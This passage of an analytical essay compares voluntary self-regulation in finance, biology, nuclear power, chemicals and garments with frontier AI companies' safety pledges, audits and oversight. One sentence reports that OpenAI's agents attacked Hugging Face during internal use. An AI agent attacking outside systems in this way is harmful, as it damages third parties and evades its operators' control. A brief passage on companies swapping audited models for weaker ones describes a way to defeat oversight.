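- **Power to act.** Only the EU may conduct monetary policy for the euro, but lending to a government in difficulty is economic policy. The treaties gave the EU no specific power to create a permanent fund, so the member states were free to create one themselves.
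- **The no bail-out clause.** The clause exists to make governments borrow at market rates and therefore budget carefully. It does not forbid all help. Loans are lawful if the recipient remains responsible for its own debts, the help is indispensable to the stability of the euro area, and strict conditions encourage sound budgets.
- **Borrowed institutions.** The member states could give the European Commission and the European Central Bank (ECB) tasks under the ESM treaty, because neither gained a power to make decisions of its own.
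- **Fundamental rights.** The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights binds member states only when they implement EU law. They were not doing so when they set up the ESM.
- **Timing.** The countries did not have to wait for the treaty amendment to take effect, since it only confirmed a power that they already had.

The judgment concerned the ESM. The court mentioned the EFSF, an earlier company, only in passing, as something the member states had established outside the EU's framework, so the judgment supports the EFSF's legality by implication.

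The last point counts against seeing the amendment as ratification, because if the states already had the power, the amendment authorized nothing new. The court ruled on November 27, 2012, seven weeks after the ESM opened. A ruling against the ESM would have closed an institution the euro area was relying on, and judges may find it hard to rule that way in such a position.

The point about fundamental rights mattered most to people in the borrowing countries. Governments had moved the rescue outside EU law to act quickly, and some of that law's protections no longer applied. In *Ledra Advertising*, a 2016 case about bank deposits in Cyprus, the court restored part of this protection. It held that the Commission must respect the Charter even when it acts for the ESM, but dismissed the depositors' claims for compensation.

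### The Troika

The strongest objections were to the conditions on the loans, which required spending cuts, tax increases and changes to labor law. The Commission, the ECB and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), together known as the Troika, negotiated and monitored these conditions in Greece, Ireland, Portugal and Cyprus.

In March 2014 the European Parliament voted 448 to 140, with 27 abstentions, for a resolution criticising the Troika. Parliament's *Enquiry report on the role and operations of the Troika* acknowledges that the rescue avoided chaotic defaults, but finds that the Troika had no appropriate basis in the EU treaties, an unclear mandate and little democratic oversight.

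Parliament also saw conflicts of interest. The Commission was acting for the lenders while it was supposed to enforce EU law, and the ECB was advising on programs for countries that owed it money. The IMF's statutes prevented it from formally appearing before parliaments. Members added that national finance ministers, who bore the political responsibility, were letting EU institutions take the blame. The center-left S&D Group's statement, *Role and operations of the Troika*, called the Troika's policies authoritarian.

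The European Commission defended the arrangement in its *Follow up to the European Parliament resolution on the enquiry* (June 2014). It argued that elected governments and parliaments had agreed to every program, that the lenders had adjusted targets when economies did worse than expected, and that Ireland, Spain and Portugal had completed their programs successfully. It also noted that an EU regulation of May 2013 had formally endorsed the Troika's involvement and set rules for its transparency.

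The argument from consent is weaker than it sounds. According to the Commission's summary of the resolution, Parliament thought that national authorities had faced a choice between possible default and accepting the terms. Buchanan and Keohane's warning about weak states that have no real choice applies well here. The regulation also took effect only when the programs were well under way and, in the Commission's words, served to "formalise existing ad hoc approaches".

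### Did the euro instruments work?

Defenders of the instruments point to the survival of the euro. The ESM's managing director later wrote that the currency union's existence had been at stake when governments created the EFSF. In the ESM's *Defending a symbol*, Jean-Claude Juncker, who then led the euro area's finance ministers, said that people who had predicted the end of the euro "were proven wrong". No country left the euro, which was a large achievement if the alternative was a series of defaults.

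The EFSF's share of the credit is less certain, because borrowing costs in Spain and Italy fell sharply only after the ECB's president, Mario Draghi, promised in July 2012 to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the currency. The harm was also severe, with unemployment in Greece passing 27% in 2013. The Commission replied that countries shut out of the markets had to cut quickly, and that smaller cuts might have led to something worse, though this cannot be tested.

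On the five tests, the EFSF does fairly well. Ministers announced it openly, it met a real gap in the EU's powers, courts heard challenges to the rescue, it had an end date, and national parliaments voted on it. The main reservation is that this temporary company led to a permanent institution with the same function. The Troika does much worse on disclosure and challenge. Its terms most affected ordinary people, who had the fewest ways to contest them.

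### How far the comparison with AI holds

Speed is the clearest similarity. The New York Clearing House acted four days after the Knickerbocker Trust closed, and euro ministers agreed on their rescue in a weekend. As with the Accord, though, the euro rescue was announced well before it was put into practice. The rescue fund, the EFSF, sold its first bonds in January 2011, more than eight months after the agreement.

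Congress wrote the clearing houses' emergency technique into law, much as California, New York and Illinois did with the safety framework. But the Federal Reserve Act of 1913 also changed who made the decisions, while the state AI laws have so far left developers to write most of their own frameworks. In that respect, the state laws are closer to the Aldrich-Vreeland Act of 1908, which was a temporary measure.

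The two financial cases also suggest that a measure's legality does not determine whether the public accepts it. The small notes of 1907 were probably illegal, yet people took them because they could spend them and expected someone to redeem them. Europe's highest court upheld the legal basis of the ESM, but many people still resented the Troika. The fact that a voluntary AI measure breaks no law may therefore be weak evidence that the public will accept it.

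The euro case fails as a precedent for private rule-making because governments owned the EFSF. Ministers' deputies sat on its board, and parliaments had to authorize its guarantees, whereas no legislature voted on the Accord. The EFSF's nearest counterpart in AI would be a testing company that several governments owned and their legislatures funded.

The clearing houses were private, but if the loan committee certified an unsound bank, the other members shared the loss, so each had a strong reason to check the committee's judgment. Under the Accord, by contrast, if one signatory's controls fail, the other five do not have to compensate anyone, and most of the harm could fall on people with no connection to any of them.

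The results of AI safety measures are also harder to judge than those of financial ones. A clearing house could see the same day whether a bank had paid its balance, and investors' reaction to the EFSF showed in bond prices within days. When a company delays a model and no disaster follows, outsiders cannot tell whether the delay prevented one, whether the safety work did, or whether the model was never dangerous. Even in finance, the quick test covered only the immediate goal, and Parliament and the Commission were still arguing about the Troika's wider effects four years later. For AI safety measures there may be no quick test at all, which makes independent access such as METR's more important than for a loan.

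Interest and a rising tax pushed banks to retire their emergency notes as soon as the panic was over, which was what the public wanted. Pausing AI training also costs a company more the longer the pause lasts, but that cost pushes the company to resume whether or not the danger has passed.

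## How did voluntary safety rules fare in science and hazardous industries?

Since the 1970s, molecular biologists, nuclear utilities, chemical companies and clothing brands have written their own safety rules, with very different arrangements for checking compliance and punishing violations.

### Recombinant DNA

By 1973 biologists could cut DNA from one organism, join it to DNA from another and grow the result in bacteria. They usually used *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut. Some biologists feared that an altered strain might escape and spread, and asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into it.

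The academy's committee, led by the biochemist Paul Berg, replied in July 1974 with a public letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974). The committee asked scientists worldwide to join it in putting off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The committee also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

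The eleven signatories admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile research might never happen. Several were leaders in the new technique, so they were restraining their own work.

Nobody inspected laboratories or threatened penalties during the pause, and many scientists protested. Even so, the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the pause as "universally observed". Nobody can be certain of that without inspections, but it is plausible because few laboratories could do the experiments, the letter named the experiments precisely, and scientists gain little from results that their colleagues would condemn.

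In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar, California, to decide whether the pause should end. They agreed that most of the work could go ahead if laboratories matched their precautions to the risk. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) set out four levels:

- **Minimal risk:** ordinary laboratory hygiene, such as no eating or smoking.
- **Low risk:** access for laboratory staff only, no sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, and safety cabinets for work that produces a fine spray.
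- **Moderate risk:** gloves, air pressure that keeps air from flowing out of the room, and microbes that grow poorly outside the laboratory.
- **High risk:** air locks, showers on leaving, treated exhaust air, and rigorously tested microbes.

Scientists were still to put off the most dangerous experiments, such as copying DNA from highly infectious organisms. The precautions were to be strict at first and change with the evidence. The statement was explicitly provisional, meant to guide individual scientists until national bodies had written their own codes.

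In June 1976, 16 months after the Asilomar conference, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines for recombinant DNA research modeled on the conference, according to Encyclopedia.com's *Asilomar Conference*. An institution that broke them could lose its federal grants, but a company spending its own money could ignore them. Congress considered several bills to cover everyone but passed none.

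### The dispute in Cambridge

Scientists had consulted mainly other scientists. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that they alone had imposed and lifted the pause. In the summer of 1976, when Harvard University was planning a laboratory for moderate-risk experiments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, Mayor Alfred Vellucci objected that nobody had asked the residents who would bear the risk.

In July 1976, two weeks after the NIH guidelines appeared, the city council called for a three-month halt to the riskier experiments. It extended the halt while a board of residents, none of them a molecular biologist, heard from scientists on both sides. The board recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with some extra safeguards, and the council passed an ordinance to that effect in February 1977.

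Consulting the residents took about seven months, and afterward the research had the backing of a local law. The residents reached nearly the same conclusion as the scientists, so a skeptic could say that consulting them changed little else. Cambridge later became a center of the biotechnology industry, which is some evidence that public involvement doesn't drive research away.

NIH began relaxing its guidelines in the late 1970s, as experiments suggested that the risks were smaller than people had feared. The lack of a disaster is therefore weak evidence about whether the pause was necessary. The pause does show that scientists could stop, set conditions and start again without a statute, at least for a few months.

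### Nuclear power

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission called for stricter regulation and urged the industry to police itself. By December, nuclear utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

Every company licensed to build or run a commercial reactor in the United States has belonged to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations since it was founded. They joined because a serious accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them.

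The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), checks compliance with the law. The institute sets higher standards of its own. NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), in a part that INPO wrote, describes how it applies them:

1. A team from the institute visits each plant about every two years. It includes staff from other utilities as well as permanent inspectors.
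2. The institute gives the plant an overall score and checks that the operator fixes the faults.
3. It sends its reports to the industry's mutual insurer, and the results affect what members pay for insurance.
4. If an operator does not respond, the institute goes to its chief executive, then to its board, and can finally suspend its membership.
5. If the institute learns of a breach of federal rules that the operator has not reported, it makes sure that the NRC hears of it.

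Chief executives have also learned one another's scores at a yearly private meeting, where those with poor scores had to explain themselves.

The institute showed its strength at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. From late 1984 its inspectors reported serious problems there, including workers asleep on duty. The NRC shut the plant in 1987. When the owner proposed a recovery plan, an industry panel convened by the institute condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs.

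By INPO's own account, American plants have since become much more reliable. It reports that the typical plant can now produce power more than 93% of the time, and that workers' radiation doses and accident rates are near record lows. But federal regulation also became stricter after 1979, so nobody can say how much of the improvement is due to INPO. Both INPO and federal inspectors missed a dangerous fault at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel.

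The arrangement depends on secrecy. The public never sees a plant's score, and members are supposed to keep the institute's documents out of lawsuits. INPO argues that staff would otherwise be less frank about problems. That may well be true, but the secrecy means that people living near a plant must rely on the NRC's separate, public inspections. The institute also risks capture, because about a third of its technical staff are on loan, mostly from the companies it judges.

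The political scientist Joseph Rees, who studied the institute, considered it highly successful but thought it had unusual advantages. There were few companies, regulation limited the competition among them, and the NRC was, in his words, a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Frontier AI developers are also few, but they compete fiercely and have no equivalent federal regulator.

### Responsible Care

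In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical companies responded with Responsible Care, a voluntary safety program without penalties. By 2000, the industry had versions of it in 45 countries, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop.

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, a trade group, brought the program to the United States in October 1989 and required all its members to join. It wanted to improve the chemical industry's safety and reputation. The share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry had fallen from 30% to 14% during the 1980s.

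*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions: The Chemical Industry's Responsible Care Program* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the program reduced pollution. The program's codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets. Members had to reduce waste continually, for example, but each decided by how much. Each company assessed its own progress and reported once a year to the industry's trade association. No outsider had to verify the report, and the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

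The study covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they were, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. For each branch of the industry and each year, they then estimated the emissions *E\** to expect from a plant with *s* employees:

*E\** = α + β₁*s* + β₂*s*²

A plant's relative performance was its actual emissions minus *E\**. A positive number meant that it polluted more than similar plants of its size.

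Companies that joined tended to be dirtier than their competitors already. After 1990, the yearly rate at which non-members reduced emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, compared with about 2 for members. Members also improved more slowly relative to similar plants, but that difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies. Their firmest conclusion is therefore that members did not improve faster than non-members.

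The industry's total emissions, weighted for toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period, but that figure alone doesn't show that the voluntary program worked. King and Lenox made a better comparison and found evidence against the program. They could do so because Congress had passed a law in 1986, partly in response to Bhopal, that required plants to report their toxic releases.

The statistical models explain only a small part of the variation between companies, and members may have looked dirtier because they reported more carefully. But Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), using different methods, reached a more negative conclusion in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants.

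The same researchers found that the program did much better on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated with one method that membership prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69%, and with another that it prevented 0.66. The program may have done better on accidents because an explosion injures the company's own workers and destroys its equipment, whereas pollution mostly harms other people. If so, voluntary rules will work best against dangers that would hurt the company itself.

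The industry responded to criticism. Its representative told the Duke Chronicle that a modernized management system had replaced the old codes and that outsiders would verify a new security program (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). Outside certification became mandatory in 2005.

Third-party certification seems to have achieved little. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) reports no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, compared 1,136 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no statistically significant effect on accidents. Both studies may have missed small benefits. But a certifier who checks that a company has a management system and follows it may not change the targets the company sets for itself. External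 auditors under the White House Accord could have the same problem, because they will assess controls that the companies design.

### Garment factories in Bangladesh

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Three weeks later clothing brands and unions signed the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013). The Accord was a private agreement that brands joined voluntarily, but it was also a contract, so it bound them once they signed.

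The Accord's first signatories were 40 brands and retailers, two global union federations and eight Bangladeshi unions, according to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*. More than 200 brands had joined by mid-2015. According to Clean Clothes Campaign's *The Accord on Safety*, the brands' main duties were to name their supplier factories, accept independent inspections of fire, electrical and structural safety, and share responsibility with the factories for paying workers while a building was closed for repairs. The program published its inspection reports and repair plans, and the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, provided a neutral chair.

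The contract's most unusual feature was binding arbitration, which let a union take a brand before a private tribunal whose decision courts could enforce. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Arbitrating Bangladesh Labor Rights* (2013) explains that an earlier agreement had included such a clause, but only two companies had signed it before the collapse. The disaster led more companies to sign a text that campaigners had already drafted.

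In 2016 the unions used this power to bring cases against two brands for failing to make suppliers fix hazards in time. Both brands settled, and one agreed to pay $2.3 million, mostly for repairs.

*Arbitrating Bangladesh Labor Rights (Part II)* (Alford, 2013) noted that Walmart and Gap were missing from the first list of signatories to the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. They and other mainly North American companies founded the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety in July 2013. Like the Accord, the Alliance inspected factories, published the results and cut off suppliers that refused to make repairs. But companies led the Alliance, unions were not parties to it, and workers' representatives could not take a member to arbitration.

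By 2018 both programs reported that their factories had fixed most of the hazards inspectors had found. James, Miles and colleagues (2018), in *Regulating factory safety in the Bangladeshi garment industry*, studied the Bangladesh Accord's inspections and concluded that private regulation can produce good results even without strong support from public regulators.

The Alliance's record counts somewhat against the view that binding arbitration was decisive. However, the Alliance covered fewer factories, and it might have achieved less without the stricter program, because some of its factories also supplied that program's members and its own members knew that critics would compare the two.

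The Bangladesh Accord gave workers' representatives real power, but neither the government nor the factory owners who had to carry out the repairs had signed it. In 2018 a Bangladeshi court ordered the program to stop operating in the country. After a settlement, a national council run by factory owners, brands and unions took over the work in 2020. The brands' contract with the unions continued in new versions, and 300 companies had signed the latest by September 2026.

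### Which features went with success?

In the nuclear and garment programs, outsiders could penalize a company that failed inspection. An insurer could charge a nuclear operator more, the NRC could close its plant, and a union could take a garment brand to arbitration. The American version of Responsible Care began with no such outside penalties. King later drew much the same lesson from a wider range of programs, writing in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective ones rely on pressure from nongovernmental organizations or the threat of regulation, along with clear and impartial evaluation.

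The pause on recombinant DNA experiments is the exception, since scientists followed it without inspectors or penalties. But it involved only a small group, who gave up a few named experiments for a few months. Once the restrictions became long-term, NIH made compliance a condition of its funding.

Who runs the program also seems to matter. INPO fears losing credibility, so it does not lobby for nuclear power. The Chemical Manufacturers Association ran Responsible Care while also working to protect the industry from outside intervention.

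Four famous cases cannot prove that any of these features caused the results. The nuclear and garment programs both combined tough inspections, money and penalties, so nobody can tell which mattered most. Success also meant something different in each case: compliance for the DNA pause, reliable operation for nuclear plants, lower emissions for chemical plants and completed repairs for garment factories. Only the studies of Responsible Care compare large numbers of members and non-members, so the least favorable finding has the strongest evidence. Similar studies of the other programs might have found them less successful than they appear.

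With that caution, the White House Accord looks more like early Responsible Care than like the nuclear institute. It does require an outside auditor or evaluator but has no penalties or outside enforcer. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is closer to the institute's inspections, and it is more open because METR can publish its findings. However, no insurer or federal regulator has to act on them.

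The table applies the five emergency tests to these programs, the two financial rescues and the White House Accord. The entries are judgments, and a program can do well on the tests without making anyone safer.

| Measure | Disclosure | Necessity | Challenge | Time limit | Ratification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing house certificates, to 1907 | Partial: public practice, but hidden figures on individual banks | Strong at first, weaker after repeated panics | Weak: no quick remedy for depositors | Partial: interest encouraged repayment, but the practice had no end date | Yes, but late: Congress acted in 1908 and 1913 |
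| European Financial Stability Facility, 2010 | Yes | Strong: the EU lacked the power and money to act alone | Yes, in national courts | Yes, though a permanent fund replaced it | Yes, by national parliaments |
| DNA pause and Asilomar, 1974–75 | Yes: public letter and statement | Uncertain: unproven danger, but no specific law | Weak until Cambridge acted in 1976 | Yes: the pause lasted until the meeting, and the guidance until national codes | Partial: NIH guidelines and a city ordinance, but no act of Congress |
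| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, 1979 | Partial: known standards, secret scores | Moderate: a real accident, but a regulator already existed | Weak within the institute; the public can turn to the NRC | None | Partial: a presidential commission urged self-policing, but no statute created the institute |
| Responsible Care in the US, 1989 | Partial: public codes, but companies assessed themselves | Weak: reputation was a main motive, and lawmakers had time to act | None within the program | None | None |
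| Bangladesh Accord, 2013 | Yes: published inspection reports | Strong: mass deaths and weak state inspection | Strong for unions; factory owners had to go to court | Yes: five years, then renewals | No legislature voted on it; a national council took over inspections |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Partial: public text, but no duty to publish audits | Serious danger and no federal statute, but state laws existed | None | None | None by December 2026 |

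## Do AI companies keep their commitments, and who can hold them to account?

King and Lenox could test Responsible Care because a law made chemical plants report their toxic releases. AI companies have produced no comparable data on safety, so researchers checking whether the companies keep their promises must rely mainly on what the companies choose to publish.

### Scoring the White House commitments

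Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 signatories of the 2023 pledge, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. The researchers worked in four steps:

1. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the wording of the pledge. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators: secure storage, a program to detect insider threats, and access only for staff who need it.
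2. They collected documents that each company had itself published by December 31, 2024, and ignored leaks and news reports.
3. Two of them separately judged all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, and the whole team settled the rest.
4. They gave each company the percentage of indicators it satisfied.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest at 13%. OpenAI led Anthropic by a single indicator, which means little because the two scorers initially disagreed on a quarter of their judgments.

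| Commitment | Average score | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking | 92% | Companies that make no sound or image models passed automatically |
| Public reporting | 64% | Every company described what its models can do |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they empower their trust and safety teams |
| Sharing information | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic shared non-public information with the government |
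| Red-teaming | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every risk the pledge names |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company showed that it helps citizens understand the technology |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Security of model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |

The study is inconsistent about the last row. Its summary gives an average of 17%, but its detailed results credit Palantir, a data analysis company, with all three security indicators. That would raise the average to 23% and leave ten companies at zero. Security is the weakest area with either figure.

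A zero means the researchers found insufficient public evidence, which does not prove a breach. Only the public reporting commitment required companies to publish anything, and companies have good reason to hide details of their defenses from thieves. Wang and colleagues reply that at least one company satisfied each security indicator, so the others could probably disclose more without helping attackers.

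A positive score doesn't prove that a company kept its commitment either, because the researchers had to trust companies' descriptions of themselves. They also gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company did other things that worked against it. For example, Meta earned the point for protecting children because it partners with child safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

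The study also can't show what the pledge changed, because it has no scores from before July 2023 and none for companies that never signed. OpenAI had already published the results of outside red-teaming of GPT-4 four months before the pledge. The companies that signed first averaged 69%, against 45% for those that joined in September 2023, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises suited the first group's existing business better. Members of the Frontier Model Forum also scored much higher than the rest (74% against 41%), but they include the largest developers, which have the most staff to write safety documents.

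The researchers mainly criticize the pledge for creating no way to monitor compliance. They suggest that companies should have had to report after six months on what they had done about each promise. Anthropic publishes a page that matches its actions to its commitments. But companies can be generous when they assess themselves. Meta maintained that releasing material to the public fulfilled its promise to share information with governments and other companies, but the researchers did not accept this.

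### The Seoul commitments

Each company that signed at Seoul in May 2024 promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025, and outsiders can easily check whether it did. Many companies published one, though some were late. Twelve published frameworks in 2025, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025), which reproduces findings of the International AI Safety Report. The update adds that implementation "can be mixed".

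The most recent broad assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven outside experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators, using public documents and the companies' survey answers. Seven of the nine had signed at Seoul. By June 2026, five of those seven had published a framework: Anthropic (graded B-), OpenAI (C+), Google DeepMind (C), Meta (C-) and xAI (D). Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu.ai) still had none, about 16 months after the deadline.

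Publishing a framework is the easy part of the Seoul pledge. The reviewers thought even the better frameworks sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who decides. At xAI, they found no procedure linking a breached threshold to a decision about release. That falls well short of the pledge xAI signed, which required it to say in advance what it would do in that case.

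The index has limits. The Future of Life Institute campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, and one indicator rewards companies for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organized. The reviewers could weigh the indicators as they liked, and they could not verify what companies told them. Mistral, which came last overall, objected that the method does not suit its approach, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Some of the criteria may indeed fit badly, because Mistral lets users download its models and cannot monitor or withdraw those copies afterward. However, Mistral had also not published the framework it promised, and its approach to releasing models does not explain that.

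### Promises that companies rewrote

A company can also avoid breaking its framework by changing it. The institute's reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models approached a danger threshold.

Anthropic's changes attracted the most criticism, because its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 had been a model for other companies. The policy originally committed Anthropic to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. In May 2025, shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, the company narrowed the security standard for such models so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The narrower standard may have been more realistic, since stopping a trusted employee from stealing a model's weights is much harder than keeping out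 an ordinary hacker, but Anthropic relaxed the requirement just as it was about to apply.

In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy replaced the commitment to pause unilaterally with a commitment to consider pausing, depending on what competitors were doing. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. It also thought that a single company could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards. In exchange, the new version provided for regular risk reports and outside review of them.

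The problem Anthropic describes is real, and a pause by one company might well achieve little. But the company knew in 2023 that it had competitors. Competition is also the main reason to want a binding promise, so a promise that a company drops under competitive pressure protects the public least when the public most needs it. One of the institute's reviewers wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

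OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements in response to competitors, and Google DeepMind effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, according to the Future of Life Institute. All four companies had promised in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. It is hard to see how a company can keep that promise if its framework makes a pause conditional on what its rivals do.

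Not every revision weakened a framework. Google DeepMind added sections on manipulation, misaligned models and its internal use of models, and Meta described possible dangers in more detail. But companies generally made their procedures fuller while loosening their promises to stop.

In the fall of 2026, Anthropic delayed training its next model, months after giving up its commitment to do so. A company can therefore show restraint without being committed to it, but outsiders cannot predict when it will.

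### Who pays, who sees the result and who can stop a release?

Several groups can pressure a company that breaks or weakens a promise, but few have much power over its model releases.

| Check | Who pays | Who sees the result | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Journalists, researchers and nonprofits | Everyone, but only what becomes public | Nobody directly |
| Employees | The company | Colleagues, unless someone speaks out | Managers; staff can only object or refuse to help |
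| Board of directors | The company | Directors | The board, if it is willing to overrule executives |
| Embedded evaluators, such as METR at Anthropic | METR's donors | The company, and the public when METR publishes | The company |
| Auditors under the Accord | The company | The board committee; no duty to publish | The company |
| US government testers | Taxpayers | Officials and the company | Not the testers, though other officials can use export controls |
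| Federal Trade Commission | Taxpayers | The agency, and the public if it brings a case | Nobody in advance; the agency acts afterward |

### Reputation, employees and boards

Bad publicity does little harm to a company whose customers and investors do not care about safety. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) was one of several July headlines about the retreat from pause pledges, but none of the four companies is known to have restored its promise in response. A company that expects a poor grade also has little reason to give the institute information. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the index and, for the first time, did not answer the institute's survey.

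Employees know much more than outsiders. Nautilus reports that the public alarm in September began with a post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic to air his concerns. Amodei's essay on pacing followed. But employees depend on the company for their salaries and often own its shares, and some sign contracts that forbid them to criticize it. The Future of Life Institute rated Meta's written policy on whistleblowers as reasonable but faulted the company for enforcing such a contract.

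A board of directors has the legal authority to stop a release but may not be free to use it. Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, for example, so the board committee that Meta promised under the Accord will oversee an executive who can replace its members. Staff committees have even less power. OpenAI's leaders can override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and the institute's reviewers could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' consent.

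### Evaluators

An evaluator's independence depends partly on how it is funded. METR relies on donations and has had a policy of not taking payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but other testers do take it. According to the institute, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have offered outside testers compensation, and almost no company had obtained a truly independent review of its safety evaluations by mid-2026.

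Outside tests can also come too late. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing of a model "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". Testing before public release was once enough for most purposes, because the main worry was what customers might do. But it doesn't prevent damage that a model causes while it is still inside the company, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. Giving outside testers continuous access, like METR's at Anthropic, could help if the company listens to them.

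Even an evaluator independent of the company can be seen as biased. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that Trump administration officials had long distrusted the groups best qualified to review AI models. Many reviewers have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good and whose supporters generally favor slowing AI development. Such ties might tempt an evaluator to exaggerate a danger, just as wanting to keep a client might tempt an auditor to play it down. Using several evaluators who have different funders and publish their methods would reduce both problems.

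### Paid auditors

The Accord lets each company choose and pay its own auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the Accord and asks who audits the AI auditors. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and stands to gain if companies have to use accredited auditors, but the question is fair.

Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, and after Enron collapsed, Congress decided in 2002 that this needed outside supervision. It created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies and required a committee of independent directors, rather than managers, to hire them. The Accord includes a similar committee but nobody to inspect the auditors. Financial auditors also check a company's books against detailed common rules, but the Accord does not define "alignment" or "robust internal controls", as the governance expert Luiza Jarovsky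 pointed out in Nautilus. An auditor may therefore have to use the company's own definitions.

Better technology will not remove the need for someone outside the company to check that it keeps its commitments. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI models while people are using them. Fifteen already have a technical basis in commercial products, but they work only if the company running the model cooperates and the user has no more than modest skills. Ansari got a second opinion on only seven of the ratings, so the exact count is uncertain.

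An uncooperative company could lie about which model it is running or tamper with the technical proof. For example, after an auditor tests and approves one version of a model, the company could serve customers a cheaper version with weaker safeguards. A certificate that the company issues to itself would not reveal the switch. The basic argument for an independent certifier is that someone other than the company has to control the evidence. Ansari notes that countries could set up shared certification authorities that no single country could build alone. Even then, none of the 20 methods was adequate against a highly capable state that was running the model itself.

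### Government testers

Government testers do not depend on the company for their income. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, does most of this testing. According to Axios' *AI+ Government*, CAISI's operating budget is $15 million, while the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that it needs $84 million a year to carry out the president's AI plan.

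Under the voluntary reviews that Trump ordered in June 2026, developers may give the government access to a model up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners (Clark, 2026, *Trump's AI Order Tests Big Tech's Appetite for Oversight*). The order does not require a license or approval. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the government has kept its rules for these reviews private, which has annoyed smaller developers. Secrecy makes it harder for developers to cheat on a test, but it also prevents the public from judging whether the test is any good.

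The US government has nonetheless stopped a release. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used its power over exports to order Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model days after its launch, citing national security. OpenAI later agreed to a government request to limit the release of GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that OpenAI's consent was voluntary in name only, since the company had seen what happened to Anthropic.

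The government can stop a dangerous model, at least for a time. But the power it used is meant for controlling exports, and officials can apply it without a published safety standard. They could use it to restrain a reckless company, but also to punish a careful one that had displeased the administration.

### The Federal Trade Commission

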